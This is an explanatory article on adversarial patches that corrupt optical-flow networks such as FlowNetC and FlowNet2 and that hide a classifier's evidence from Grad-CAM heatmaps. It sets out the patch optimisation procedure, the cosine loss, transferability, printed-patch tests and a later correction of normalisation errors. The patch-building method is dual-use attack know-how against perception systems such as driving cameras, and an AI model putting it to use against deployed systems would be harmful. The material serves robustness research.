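# Adversarial attacks on optical-flow networks and on saliency-based explanations of neural networks

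## Optical flow, attribution maps and adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small printed or pasted pattern optimised to make a neural network fail. Researchers first built such patches against image classifiers, which assign a label such as "banana" to a photograph. Later, *Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) used patches to corrupt the motion that a network estimates between two video frames. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) introduced patches that change a classifier's answer without showing up in the heatmap meant to show what caused that answer.

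### Optical flow

Optical flow is the apparent 2D displacement of each pixel between two video frames. The word "apparent" matters: a smooth white ball that spins in place produces no flow, while a still ball under a moving lamp produces some. The classical definition starts from brightness constancy, the assumption that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. If $I(x, y, t)$ is the brightness at pixel $(x, y)$ in frame $t$, the flow $(u, v)$ at that pixel should satisfy

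$$I(x, y, t) = I(x+u,\ y+v,\ t+1).$$

Suppose a bright rivet on a lorry sits at pixel (200, 120) in the first frame and at (205, 120) in the second. The flow at (200, 120) is then (5, 0). The equation alone would not find this flow, because many other pixels in the second frame have the same grey value and also satisfy it. Horn and Schunck, who pioneered the classical approach, therefore also assumed that neighbouring pixels move alike, and searched for the flow field that violates the two assumptions least. This works unless the light changes or a shadow passes. Teed and Deng (2020), in *RAFT*, also list fast-moving objects, occlusion, motion blur and textureless surfaces among the problems that still limit the best systems.

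The usual measure of accuracy is the end-point error (EPE), the distance in pixels between the estimated flow vector and a reference vector, averaged over all pixels. Lower is better. If a network estimates (2, 4) for the rivet, whose true flow is (5, 0), the error is (3, −4), which has length $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ pixels. If three neighbouring pixels have errors of 2, 1 and 0, the EPE over the four is 2. Because the EPE is an average, it does not show where the errors are. An error of 100 pixels on one hundredth of the image and none elsewhere gives the same EPE as an error of one pixel everywhere.

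Reference flow for real video is hard to get because the motion of each pixel can't be read directly from the footage. KITTI, a benchmark of driving scenes, gets it by recording a scene with a camera and a 3D laser scanner at the same time. Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2015) note in *FlowNet* that this method assumes a rigid scene in which only the observer moves, gives no flow for the sky, and covers about half the pixels of a frame. The 2012 edition of KITTI contains only static scenes, while the 2015 edition adds moving objects, whose motion human annotators worked out, and has larger displacements and stronger lighting changes. A second common benchmark, Sintel, comes from an animated film, so the rendering software supplies exact flow for every pixel.

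Before attacking five networks, Ranjan and colleagues measured their EPE on KITTI 2015 without tuning any of them to KITTI. It ranged from 11.03 pixels for the best network to 20.26 for the worst. EpicFlow, a method built around classical matching and optimisation, reached 4.52. Networks were attractive for their speed as much as their accuracy, since classical methods solve a slow optimisation problem for every pair of frames.

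Optical flow is used in action recognition (labelling what people in a video are doing), video editing, robotics and driving. Research on attacks focuses mostly on driving, but Ranjan and colleagues wrote only that flow networks "could become an important component" of self-driving cars, not that cars already depend on them.

### How networks estimate flow

A convolutional network applies small learned filters to an image in successive layers, replacing the colour at each location with a vector of numbers called features. To estimate flow, a network has to match the features of one frame to those of the other. Flow networks differ mostly in how they organise the search for matches.

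Fischer and colleagues introduced FlowNetC, an encoder-decoder network. Its encoder passes both frames through identical layers that shrink the image and so enlarge the receptive field, the area of the input image that can influence one unit. A correlation layer compares the two frames, and more layers compress the result. The decoder then enlarges it in four steps to a quarter of the input resolution, adding finer features from the encoder at each step, and plain interpolation then brings it to full size. There was too little labelled video to train such a network, so the researchers made 22,872 artificial image pairs in which rendered chairs move across photographs from Flickr. FlowNet2, a later and larger model that often appears in work on attacks, stacks several of these networks.

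The correlation layer is worth a closer look. It takes in two feature maps, $\mathbf{f}_1$ from the first frame and $\mathbf{f}_2$ from the second. For a location $\mathbf{x}_1$ in the first and a candidate location $\mathbf{x}_2$ in the second, it computes the dot product of the two feature vectors:

$$c(\mathbf{x}_1, \mathbf{x}_2) = \langle \mathbf{f}_1(\mathbf{x}_1),\ \mathbf{f}_2(\mathbf{x}_2) \rangle.$$

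(The general version sums this over a small window around each location; FlowNetC uses a window of one.) A high value means a good match. To limit computation, the layer compares only candidates near $\mathbf{x}_1$. In FlowNetC these lie up to 20 positions away in each direction, in steps of two, which makes 21 × 21 = 441 candidates. The output is therefore a map with 441 matching scores at each location. The layer has no trainable weights, so training changes the features that go into it and the layers that process its output.

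In *PWC-Net* (2017), Sun, Yang and colleagues based the design of their spatial-pyramid network on classical methods. The network builds a pyramid of seven levels, from the image itself down to features at 1/64 of the resolution, and starts at the coarsest. One step there equals 64 pixels in the full image, so a search of four steps each way covers large motions. At the next level, the network uses this rough flow to warp the second frame's features, shifting them back by the motion found so far. The correlation at that level then only has to cover the remaining motion, which is why a small search range is enough at every level, according to *Models Matter, So Does Training* (2018), a follow-up study of the same network. A final sub-network refines the result, using filters that skip over neighbouring inputs to widen the receptive field. Papers in this line call the table of matching scores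 a "cost volume". In PWC-Net, it is a correlation layer's output divided by the length of the feature vectors. SpyNet, an older and much smaller pyramid network, warps the image in the same way but has no correlation layer.

RAFT, from Teed and Deng, is a recurrent network that applies the same update step repeatedly. It first computes features at an eighth of the input resolution and correlates every location in the first frame with every location in the second. For a frame of 384 × 1280 pixels, that means 48 × 160 = 7,680 locations and about 59 million scores. RAFT also keeps coarser copies of this table of scores, made by averaging over neighbouring locations in the second frame. It then sets the flow to zero everywhere. In each round, it looks up the scores around the location the current flow estimate points to, and a small recurrent unit turns them into a correction. Teed and Deng chose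 a single fine flow field because coarse-to-fine networks have trouble recovering from early mistakes at a coarse level and tend to miss small, fast objects. Trained on synthetic data alone, RAFT reached an EPE of 5.04 pixels on KITTI, against 8.36 for the best earlier network with the same training.

### Attribution maps

A person can roughly check a flow field by comparing it with the two frames, but a classifier's label does not show how the network arrived at it. An attribution map, or saliency map, is a heatmap meant to show this by assigning each image region a share in the prediction. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it shows what the network actually used, regardless of whether it looks sensible to a person. There are many ways to make these maps, and three matter most for what follows.

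The oldest of the three uses the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a linear classifier, where the weight on a pixel directly gives the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates the score $S_c$ for class $c$ reasonably well:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

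The map shows the size of $w$ at each pixel, taking the largest value among the three colour channels. One backward pass through the network, the same computation used in training, produces the whole map. The map measures sensitivity, meaning how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Sensitivity is close to importance but not identical to it. A region can carry most of the evidence for a class and still have a gradient near zero if the score has levelled off, so that a little more or less of that evidence barely changes it.

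Occlusion is cruder but in some ways more convincing, because it changes the image and records the effect on the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and noted the classifier's output at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball". The method requires one run of the network per position. When two regions are each sufficient for the label, the map shows neither, because covering one alone changes the output little.

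Grad-CAM is the method that Subramanya and colleagues set out to attack. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels, on the grounds that such layers respond to meaningful things like object parts and still keep track of where they are. A layer of this kind has many channels, each a small grid of activations $A^k$. The method first gives each channel a weight for the class $c$ in question, by averaging the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions of the grid:

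$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{(i,j)} \partial y^c \big/ \partial A^k_{ij}.$$

It then adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

If two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a position where their activations are 4 and 3 has a map value of 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. Where the activations are 1 and 5, the sum is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the map value is zero. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative sums to zero because they probably belong to other classes in the picture, and found that maps without this step located objects less well. Each channel has one weight for the entire image, and the map's grid is coarse. In VGG, a widely used classifier, the grid is 14 × 14, so each cell of the enlarged map covers roughly 16 × 16 pixels of a standard 224 × 224 input.

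Grad-CAM's maps resemble those from occlusion but take a small fraction of the computation, which partly explains the method's popularity. The abstract of the Grad-CAM paper also lists robustness to adversarial images among its merits. Subramanya and colleagues chose the method partly because it had done well in earlier sanity checks on attribution maps.

### Adversarial examples and the patch

The term "adversarial examples" goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small for people to notice could alter a network's prediction. The change has to be calculated. The same altered images often fooled other networks, including ones with different layers or training data.

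Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a linear model. Let the model multiply each of $n$ input values by a weight, and let $m$ be the average size of a weight. An attacker who may shift each value by at most $\epsilon$ shifts it up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. All the small effects then point the same way, and the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 input values, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, that makes about 10, although no single value has visibly changed. For a real network the gradient takes the place of the weights, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

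$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the network's error on image $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. On handwritten digits, with a larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Whether near-linearity is the full story is another question, and theoretical papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still work on the phenomenon.

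A change of this sort, spread over the whole image and limited in size, is called a perturbation. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) removed the limit on the size of the change and restricted its area instead. The attacker may choose any pixel values inside a small mask but changes nothing outside it. People can see the patch, but many systems run without anyone checking each input, and a person who notices a colourful sticker may take it for decoration.

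To optimise the patch $p$, the procedure draws a training image $x$, a location $l$ and a transformation $t$ (a rotation and a scale) at random, pastes the patch in accordingly, and computes the classifier's probability for a target class $\hat{y}$. It then adjusts the patch's pixels along the gradient to raise that probability, and repeats with new draws. Written as one formula, with $A$ for the operation of pasting, the aim is

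$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big].$$

Averaging over so many situations keeps the patch from relying on any particular background. In the best-known demonstration, VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers placed a printed patch beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted into test images at the same range of sizes, was far less effective than the patch, so resemblance to the target object cannot explain the effect. Brown and colleagues argue that because a photograph may contain several items but has only one correct label, the network learns to detect the most salient item, and that the patch is more salient than any real object.

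They also predicted that networks that label each part of an image separately would label a toaster patch as a toaster, and that the patch would not affect labels elsewhere in the image. Flow networks also give an output for every pixel, but Ranjan and colleagues found that in some of them a patch damaged the output far outside the area it covered.

How much an attack proves depends on what the attacker had to know. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker has neither. A black-box attacker can instead optimise a patch on other networks and hope that it works on the target. Brown and colleagues tested their patch this way, training it on four classifiers and attacking a fifth. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, cites another method, which uses reinforcement learning to find the patch by trial and error. Black-box patches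 generally need to be larger. Brown and colleagues' patch had some effect on a commercial image-recognition app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

An attack is universal if one patch or perturbation works on many images it was not optimised for. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single barely visible perturbation for each network and added it to images they had not used to compute it. This changed the label of 78% to 94% of those images, depending on the network. Brown's patch is universal in this sense. Ranjan and colleagues use the word differently, for a patch they optimised on two flow networks together so that it would also work against other networks.

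### A cause in a known place

Most attempts to judge an attribution map run into the same difficulty, which is that nobody knows the right answer. If a map for "French bulldog" highlights the dog, it may be faithful, or it may merely agree with what a person expects while the network in fact relied on the sofa. A patch gets around this. Let $m$ be a mask that equals 1 inside the patch area and 0 elsewhere, and let $z$ be the patch. The attacked image is

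$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1-m) + z \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Everything outside the mask is identical in $x$ and $\tilde{x}$. If the classifier's answer changes from "French bulldog" to "soccer ball", the change came from inside the mask, and the experimenter knows exactly where that is.

Ranjan and colleagues used this control to test optical-flow networks. They pasted the same patch at the same place in both frames, so the true flow was zero inside the patch and unchanged around it, and optimised the patch to reverse the estimated flow vectors. Any change in the estimated flow outside the patch was therefore an error caused by the patch. Subramanya and colleagues used the known patch location to check Grad-CAM's explanations. With an ordinary patch, Grad-CAM for "soccer ball" highlighted the patch, as it should. They then optimised the patch again with a penalty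 for any Grad-CAM heat inside the patch region. The classifier still predicted "soccer ball", but Grad-CAM now highlighted a different part of the image.

Perturbing the whole image could not have shown whether an attribution map is wrong. Subramanya and colleagues argue that such a perturbation might strengthen real features in another part of the picture, and a map that moved there would then be correct. Patches leave some of the same doubt, because the network may combine the patch with unchanged pixels, for example by responding more strongly to something round in the background. A map that gives part of the credit to the background is therefore not necessarily wrong, but one that gives the patch almost none is much harder to defend.

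## How a patch is optimised to corrupt motion estimates

Brown and colleagues attacked a classifier by raising the probability of one chosen label. A flow network instead outputs vectors, which can be wrong in many ways, so Ranjan and colleagues had to choose what kind of error the patch should cause. They also needed reference flow to measure that error on far more frames than anyone had annotated.

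### Building the patch

KITTI 2015 has only 200 annotated training pairs, and even their annotations have gaps. Ranjan and colleagues therefore ran the network on clean frames and treated its output as correct, which is known as using pseudo ground truth. This let them use about 32,000 unlabelled KITTI frames, and an attacker could use any other video in the same way. However, the optimisation pushes the estimate away from the network's usual answer, which may itself be wrong. Suppose a car's true flow is (3, 0) and the network estimates (−3, 0) on the clean frames. A patch that reverses this estimate makes it correct, but this still counts as a success in the optimisation. The researchers used the annotated frames to measure the damage a finished patch did.

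In each round of optimisation, the network first estimates the flow $f$ between two clean frames. The program then picks a random position, a rotation within ±10° and a change in size within ±5%, and pastes the circular patch into both frames with the same settings. The network estimates the flow $\tilde f$ between the patched frames. The program compares $\tilde f$ with $f$, computes how each pixel of the patch affects the result, and adjusts those pixels by gradient descent. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. If an adjustment pushes a colour value outside the valid range, the program clips it to the nearest valid value, as Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Detection Defenses*.

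A patch at the same place in both frames corresponds to a sticker on the windscreen in front of a car's camera. A patch on a traffic sign or another vehicle would move through the image, and Ranjan and colleagues tested a moving patch separately. The ranges for rotation and size are narrow because wider ones would have taken much more computation, so the procedure does not optimise the patch to work upside down or at half its size.

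The optimisation also takes some trial and error. The instructions for the public code, in the OECD's *Flow Attack* entry, recommend at least five runs at each of two learning rates (the step size of each adjustment), 1,000 and 10,000. Each run makes 30 passes through the training data. The lower rate gave the best patch for FlowNetC, and the higher rate gave the best for FlowNet2. The published patches are thus probably the best of several attempts, and a single run may well produce a weaker one.

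### What the loss rewards

The loss is the number that the optimisation tries to make as small as possible. Here it is the cosine of the angle between the clean flow and the attacked flow:

$$\hat p = \arg\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{(I_t, I_{t+1}),\, l,\, \delta}\left[\frac{f \cdot \tilde f}{\|f\|\,\|\tilde f\|}\right].$$

The average runs over frame pairs, positions $l$ and transformations $\delta$ (the rotation and scaling). The formula shows a single vector, but a flow field has one at every pixel, so the program also averages the cosine over the image. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a pixel whose clean flow is (3, 0), four possible attacked flows compare as follows:

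| Attacked flow | Cosine | End-point error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | −1 | 6 |
| (−0.3, 0) | −1 | 3.3 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 4.2 |
| (30, 0) | 1 | 27 |

The loss rewards a reversed direction and ignores the vector's length. An estimate of (30, 0) is ten times too fast and has by far the largest end-point error, but its cosine is the same as if the patch had done nothing. In a blog post for Autonomous Vision, their research group's site, the researchers gave the example of a car that approaches at 10 km/h while the attacked network estimates that it is moving away at 100 km/h. The loss rewards the reversal but not the tenfold speed, so any error in speed is a by-product.

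The gradient of the cosine shows which pixels matter most during the optimisation. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, the gradient with respect to the attacked flow has length

$$\left\|\frac{\partial \cos\theta}{\partial \tilde f}\right\| = \frac{|\sin\theta|}{\|\tilde f\|}.$$

This gradient is zero when the attacked flow points in the same direction as the clean flow, and largest when the two are at right angles. It also shrinks as the attacked flow gets longer. At the same angle, it is ten times as large for a pixel with an estimated motion of 1 pixel as for one with a motion of 10 pixels, so slow parts of the scene influence the optimisation more than fast ones.

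Because the loss averages the cosine over the whole image, it favours patches whose effect spreads beyond the area they cover. A patch that covers 2% of the frame and reverses the flow only inside its own area lowers the average cosine from 1 to just 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. To lower it much further, the patch has to change the flow in places it does not cover. The loss doesn't distinguish, however, between a few reversed vectors and many vectors turned by a smaller angle. The average is 0.5 if one vector in four is reversed, and it is also 0.5 if all four turn by 60°.

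Scheurer and colleagues re-used this loss but left the patch area out of the average altogether, because the correct flow under a patch depends on how the patch is interpreted. If it is treated as an object in the scene, the correct flow is the patch's own motion, which is zero for a sticker on the windscreen. If it is treated as an attack on the image, the correct flow is that of the road or car behind it. Ranjan and colleagues took the first view when measuring errors, setting the reference flow under a static patch to zero.

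In *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) compared the cosine loss with two others by testing how close each could bring RAFT's estimate to a chosen target. They used a faint perturbation over the whole image instead of a patch. With the reversed flow as the target, the estimate ended an average of 22.48 pixels away from it under a loss based on end-point error, and 129.44 pixels away under the cosine loss. RAFT's clean flow was about 32 pixels long on average in these frames, so the estimate started about 65 pixels from the target, and the attack with the cosine loss left it about twice as far away.

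An attack with the cosine loss can still do damage. The supplement, *Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Optical Flow Robustness*, reports that it moved RAFT's estimate 81.35 pixels from its clean value, compared with 44.11 pixels for the loss based on end-point error. With a different method of keeping the colours valid, the cosine loss moved the estimate less than the end-point-error loss did (40.19 against 47.99 pixels). When the target was zero motion, the cosine loss had no effect, because a vector has no angle to zero. The cosine loss can be good enough for an attacker who only wants the flow to be badly wrong, but another loss is better for producing a particular false motion.

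### Patches made for one network

In the white-box test, Ranjan and colleagues optimised patches of four sizes for each of five networks: FlowNetC, FlowNet2, SpyNet, PWC-Net and Back2Future, a pyramid network similar to PWC-Net but trained without labelled flow. For every frame pair in the KITTI 2015 training set, they resized both frames to 384 × 1280 pixels and pasted the patch at a random position. The table gives the resulting EPE in pixels.

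| Network | No patch | 25 px (0.1%) | 51 px (0.5%) | 102 px (2.1%) | 153 px (4.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.24 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

The first two rows are corrected at the end of this section. The percentages are the share of the image that a square as wide as the patch would cover. The patches are circles, so they cover about a fifth less.

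If the reported figures are right, the smallest patch, covering 0.1% of the image, doubles FlowNetC's error and raises FlowNet2's by 43%. The largest patch multiplies FlowNetC's error by 6.5. The paper mentions increases of "about 400-500%" right after a remark on very small patches, but only the two largest patches cause increases that big.

An average error of 95 pixels is more than reversing the flow would normally cause. If the typical motion is around 32 pixels, as it was for RAFT on similar frames, reversing every vector gives an error of around 65. Under attack, FlowNetC must therefore produce vectors that are much too long as well as wrongly directed, even though the loss does not reward length. This fits the findings of Ranjan and colleagues, who report noisy flow over large areas and, in many cases, moving objects that vanish completely from the flow field.

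The patches raise the EPE of the three pyramid networks by at most 1.5 pixels, and the largest patch harms SpyNet and Back2Future less than the second largest does. Ranjan and colleagues saw that the damage in PWC-Net and Back2Future stayed inside the patch. But if PWC-Net's average increase of 1.49 pixels comes entirely from a circle covering less than 4% of the frame, the error inside that circle has risen by tens of pixels.

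Comparing the attacked flow with the true flow can also hide the effect of an attack. Suppose a pixel is truly still, the network estimates (5, 0), and the patch changes this to (−5, 0). The estimate has moved by 10 pixels, but its error is 5 both before and after. The problem is worst for inaccurate networks such as SpyNet, whose clean EPE is 20 pixels. Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore proposed measuring robustness as the distance between the attacked flow and the network's own clean flow, and reporting accuracy separately. Later work on patches by Scheurer and colleagues does the same, which is why its numbers differ so much from those of 2019.

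### One patch for several networks

An attacker who sticks a patch on a road sign will rarely have the weights of the networks in passing cars. Ranjan and colleagues therefore optimised a single "universal" patch on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together, then tested it on all five networks and two classical methods, EpicFlow and LDOF.

They also made the patch move as a real object would. The program picks a random place in the first frame and a random depth between the camera and the objects behind the patch. It then uses the car's recorded motion to work out where a fixed object at that point would appear in the second frame, and warps the patch to match. Where KITTI has no record of the camera's motion, the patch stays still. The table shows the EPE for this moving patch, with the patch area included and excluded, and for a patch that stays fixed relative to the camera.

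| Method | No patch | Moving patch | Moving patch, its area excluded | Static patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 36.13 | 34.18 | 30.99 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.01 | 11.08 | 11.16 |
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 86.12 | 80.69 | 77.78 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.39 | 20.50 | 20.65 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 17.44 | 17.59 | 17.76 |
| EpicFlow | 4.52 | 4.66 | – | 4.57 |
| LDOF | 9.20 | 9.17 | – | 9.30 |

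Excluding the patch area barely lowers FlowNetC's error, so nearly all the damage is outside the patch. Ranjan and colleagues found that a patch could disturb up to half of the image and did most harm near the centre. The optimisation used only static patches, but a moving patch did more damage than a static one to both FlowNetC and FlowNet2.

The term "universal" is too strong, however. PWC-Net was one of the networks used to optimise the patch, yet its error is slightly lower with the moving patch than without any patch. These numbers show an effect on only one of the two types of network that the paper says the patch can attack. The patch hardly changes the error of the classical methods.

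The main evidence that the patch works on a network outside the optimisation is its effect on FlowNetC, which isn't an independent case. FlowNet2 includes a FlowNetC in its stack of networks, so a patch optimised to disrupt FlowNet2 has already been optimised against the same design, though not necessarily the same weights.

This transferred patch caused larger errors in FlowNetC than a patch optimised for that network. The paper gives the size of the universal patch as about 0.5% of the image in one place and about 1% in another. FlowNetC's own patch caused an error of 40.27 pixels at 0.5% of the image, and the error reached 82.41 pixels only with a patch of 2.1%. The white-box optimisation evidently did not find the strongest patch, so its results are not an upper limit on the error a patch of a given size can cause.

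### The printed patch

Ranjan and colleagues printed the universal patch at 1200 dpi and eight times its original size, filmed it in a real scene, and ran FlowNetC and FlowNet2 on the video. The stationary patch disrupted FlowNetC equally whether the camera was still or moving, but it disrupted FlowNet2 more when the camera moved. When a person stepped in front of the patch and covered it, the flow from FlowNetC returned to normal, which rules out the lighting, the room and the camera as the cause.

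The evidence from this test is visual. Nobody had measured the true flow in the filmed scene, so the researchers could not calculate EPE. They tested only the two networks that had already done badly in the digital tests, and they did not film from a moving car or systematically vary the weather and distance. The test does show that the attack can still work after being printed and filmed, which alters colours and blurs fine detail. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (2026) continues the research on physical attacks, using infrared.

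### The normalisation error

Two years after the attack appeared, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) reported a mistake in it. A network's input should have the same numerical form as its training data. For FlowNetC and FlowNet2, this means scaling colour values from 0 to 1 and then subtracting the average of each colour channel. Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the values from −1 to 1 instead.

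The wrong scaling doubles the contrast of the image. Take two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.8 in a channel whose average is 0.4. The correct inputs are −0.2 and 0.4, which are 0.6 apart. With the wrong scaling they are −0.6 and 0.6, which are 1.2 apart. Both networks therefore received images unlike those they had trained on, which made them less accurate even without a patch. The wrong scaling may also have strengthened the patch. When Schrodi and colleagues attacked FlowNetC with black-and-white stripes, the error rose steeply with the contrast between the stripes.

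They optimised new patches under both schemes and measured the EPE again:

| Network and scaling | No patch | 102 px patch | 153 px patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC, as in 2019 | 14.52 | 94.51 | 197.00 |
| FlowNetC, corrected | 11.50 | 52.66 | 51.99 |
| FlowNet2, as in 2019 | 11.82 | 27.59 | 43.14 |
| FlowNet2, corrected | 10.07 | 12.40 | 13.36 |

These numbers are for the worst position of the patch. Schrodi and colleagues moved it across each image in steps of 25 pixels, kept the highest error for each image, and averaged these errors. The 2019 figures are for random positions, so the corrected 52.66 for FlowNetC can't be compared directly with the earlier 82.41. A fairer comparison comes from another experiment in the same paper, where FlowNetC had an EPE of 25.95 with a 102-pixel adversarial patch pasted at random positions. The patch raised the error by about 126% in that experiment,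 compared with the 466% reported in the 2019 paper.

FlowNetC remains vulnerable after the correction, and Schrodi and colleagues state that the 2019 result still holds for it. The correction does weaken the finding that larger patches do more harm, since FlowNetC's corrected error is no higher with a 153-pixel patch than with a 102-pixel one.

The claim that FlowNet2, an encoder-decoder network, is fragile while pyramid networks are robust largely no longer holds. A 102-pixel patch at the worst position raises FlowNet2's error by 23%, but in the same tests the error of PWC-Net, a pyramid network, rises by 44%, from 12.55 to 18.08 pixels. Only FlowNetC still stands out as fragile. In a separate test, Schmalfuss and colleagues optimised 102-pixel patches for several networks and measured how far each patch moved the flow from its clean value. The flow moved by 0.99 pixels for FlowNet2, less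 than the 1.38 for SpyNet and the 1.37 for PWC-Net.

The mistake did not affect the results for SpyNet, PWC-Net, Back2Future or the classical methods. The universal-patch figures for FlowNetC and FlowNet2, however, start from the same clean errors as the white-box figures, 14.56 and 11.90, which implies that the researchers prepared the images in the same way. The attacked errors of 86.12 and 36.13 pixels are therefore probably too high as well. The filmed test has no figures to correct, and its result for FlowNetC is easier to believe than its result for FlowNet2.

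It is still unclear how badly a patch damages FlowNetC. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues optimised 100-pixel patches for seven networks, trying several settings for each and keeping the strongest patch. Outside the patch area, FlowNetC's flow changed by 73.74 pixels on average, compared with 0.33 to 2.17 pixels for the other six networks. Schrodi and colleagues, who placed patches at random positions, measured a total error of only 25.95 pixels for FlowNetC. The two set-ups clearly differ, because FlowNetC's clean error was 15.42 pixels in one and 11.50 in the other. But both studies found that a patch damages FlowNetC far more than any other network they tested.

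## Why some flow networks fail and others do not

Ranjan and colleagues inspected the activations inside flow networks to find out why patches harm some much more than others, and attributed the difference to the encoder-decoder design. Two years later, Schrodi and colleagues replaced some of those activations during an attack and measured how the error changed. Their results suggested that the cause was the correlation layer, particularly the small area of the image on which each of FlowNetC's matching scores depends.

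### The Zero-Flow test

Ranjan and colleagues wanted an input for which the correct flow is obvious at every pixel. They generated an image by choosing each pixel at random, pasted their universal patch into it, and gave the network the same image as both frames. Nothing moves between two identical frames, so the correct flow is zero everywhere. If $I$ is the noise image, $\tilde I$ the same image with the patch, and $F$ the network, then a network that withstands the patch should satisfy

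$$F(I, I) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad F(\tilde I, \tilde I) = 0.$$

They also expected every layer $k$ to produce the same feature map in both cases, $F_k(\tilde I, \tilde I) = F_k(I, I)$. This condition is too strict, because a layer that responds to image content will respond differently inside the patch even if the final flow is correct. The comparison still helps trace where the patch's effect spreads and grows.

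FlowNetC's activations were low in all layers without the patch. When the patch was added, the area it affected grew from layer to layer and filled the entire image by the end of the encoder. The decoder's deconvolution layers, which enlarge the feature maps again, narrowed the affected area but strongly amplified the activations. The layers that predict flow combine features from the encoder and the decoder, so they received both the widespread disturbance and the amplified activations, and the estimated flow was wrong over large areas.

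In PWC-Net, activations in the correlation layers stayed low with or without the patch. Its coarsest levels estimated large motion where there was none, even without the patch, but the finer levels seemed to compensate. Its deconvolution layers also amplified activations in both cases and left checkerboard patterns in the feature maps. Back2Future, which shares much of PWC-Net's design, estimated reasonable flow even at the coarse levels.

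The test also exposed a weakness unrelated to the patch. Random noise is statistically the same everywhere, so a network that treats all positions alike should respond to it about evenly. But the activations of all the networks examined varied across the image.

Ranjan and colleagues concluded that encoder-decoder networks are vulnerable because they spread and amplify the effect of the patch, and that classical ideas such as image pyramids and correlations make a network more robust. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. The patch affects PWC-Net less, even though its deconvolution layers also amplify activations, and FlowNetC did worst of all despite having a correlation layer. The wrong scaling of colour values may have affected this test too, if the researchers prepared the noise images the same way as the KITTI frames.

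### An encoder-decoder without a correlation layer

Fischer and colleagues had also built FlowNetS, a simpler version of FlowNetC that has no correlation layer. It stacks the two frames into a single input and estimates the motion with ordinary convolutional layers. The researchers were surprised that it learned to estimate flow with competitive accuracy.

The encoder-decoder design does not seem to explain FlowNetC's failure, because FlowNetS is also an encoder-decoder network, with no image pyramid, and it fails much less badly. In the corrected tests by Schrodi and colleagues, a 102-pixel patch at the worst position raised FlowNetC's EPE by 358%, but raised FlowNetS's by only 21%, from 14.33 to 17.35. A 153-pixel patch raised FlowNetS's EPE only to 17.92.

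There was a hint of this in the appendix of the 2019 paper by Ranjan and colleagues. FlowNet2 stacks both kinds of network, and they remarked that its FlowNetS parts seemed less vulnerable than its FlowNetC part in the Zero-Flow test.

The comparison shows that the encoder-decoder design is not enough on its own to cause the failure, although a decoder may still make existing damage worse. It does not prove that the correlation layer is the cause, because the two networks also differ in other ways, such as FlowNetC's separate processing of the frames, and each has its own learned weights. A stricter test has to change only one thing inside a single network.

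### Replacing features during an attack

Schrodi and colleagues did this with FlowNetC, in which two routes connect the early layers to the later ones. One goes through the correlation layer. The other goes through a small convolutional layer that bypasses the correlation layer and carries image features forward without any matching.

The experiment ran the network twice on each image. In the first run, the researchers pasted a 102-pixel patch of random noise at a random position and saved the network's feature maps. In the second, they pasted an adversarial patch of the same size at the same position, but overwrote the output of one part of the network with the saved maps. The remaining layers ran as usual. Both patches hide the same part of the scene, so any difference between the two runs comes from the patch's pattern and not from the pixels it covers.

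| Output replaced | EPE before | EPE after |
|---|---|---|
| Features entering the correlation layer | 25.95 | 11.31 |
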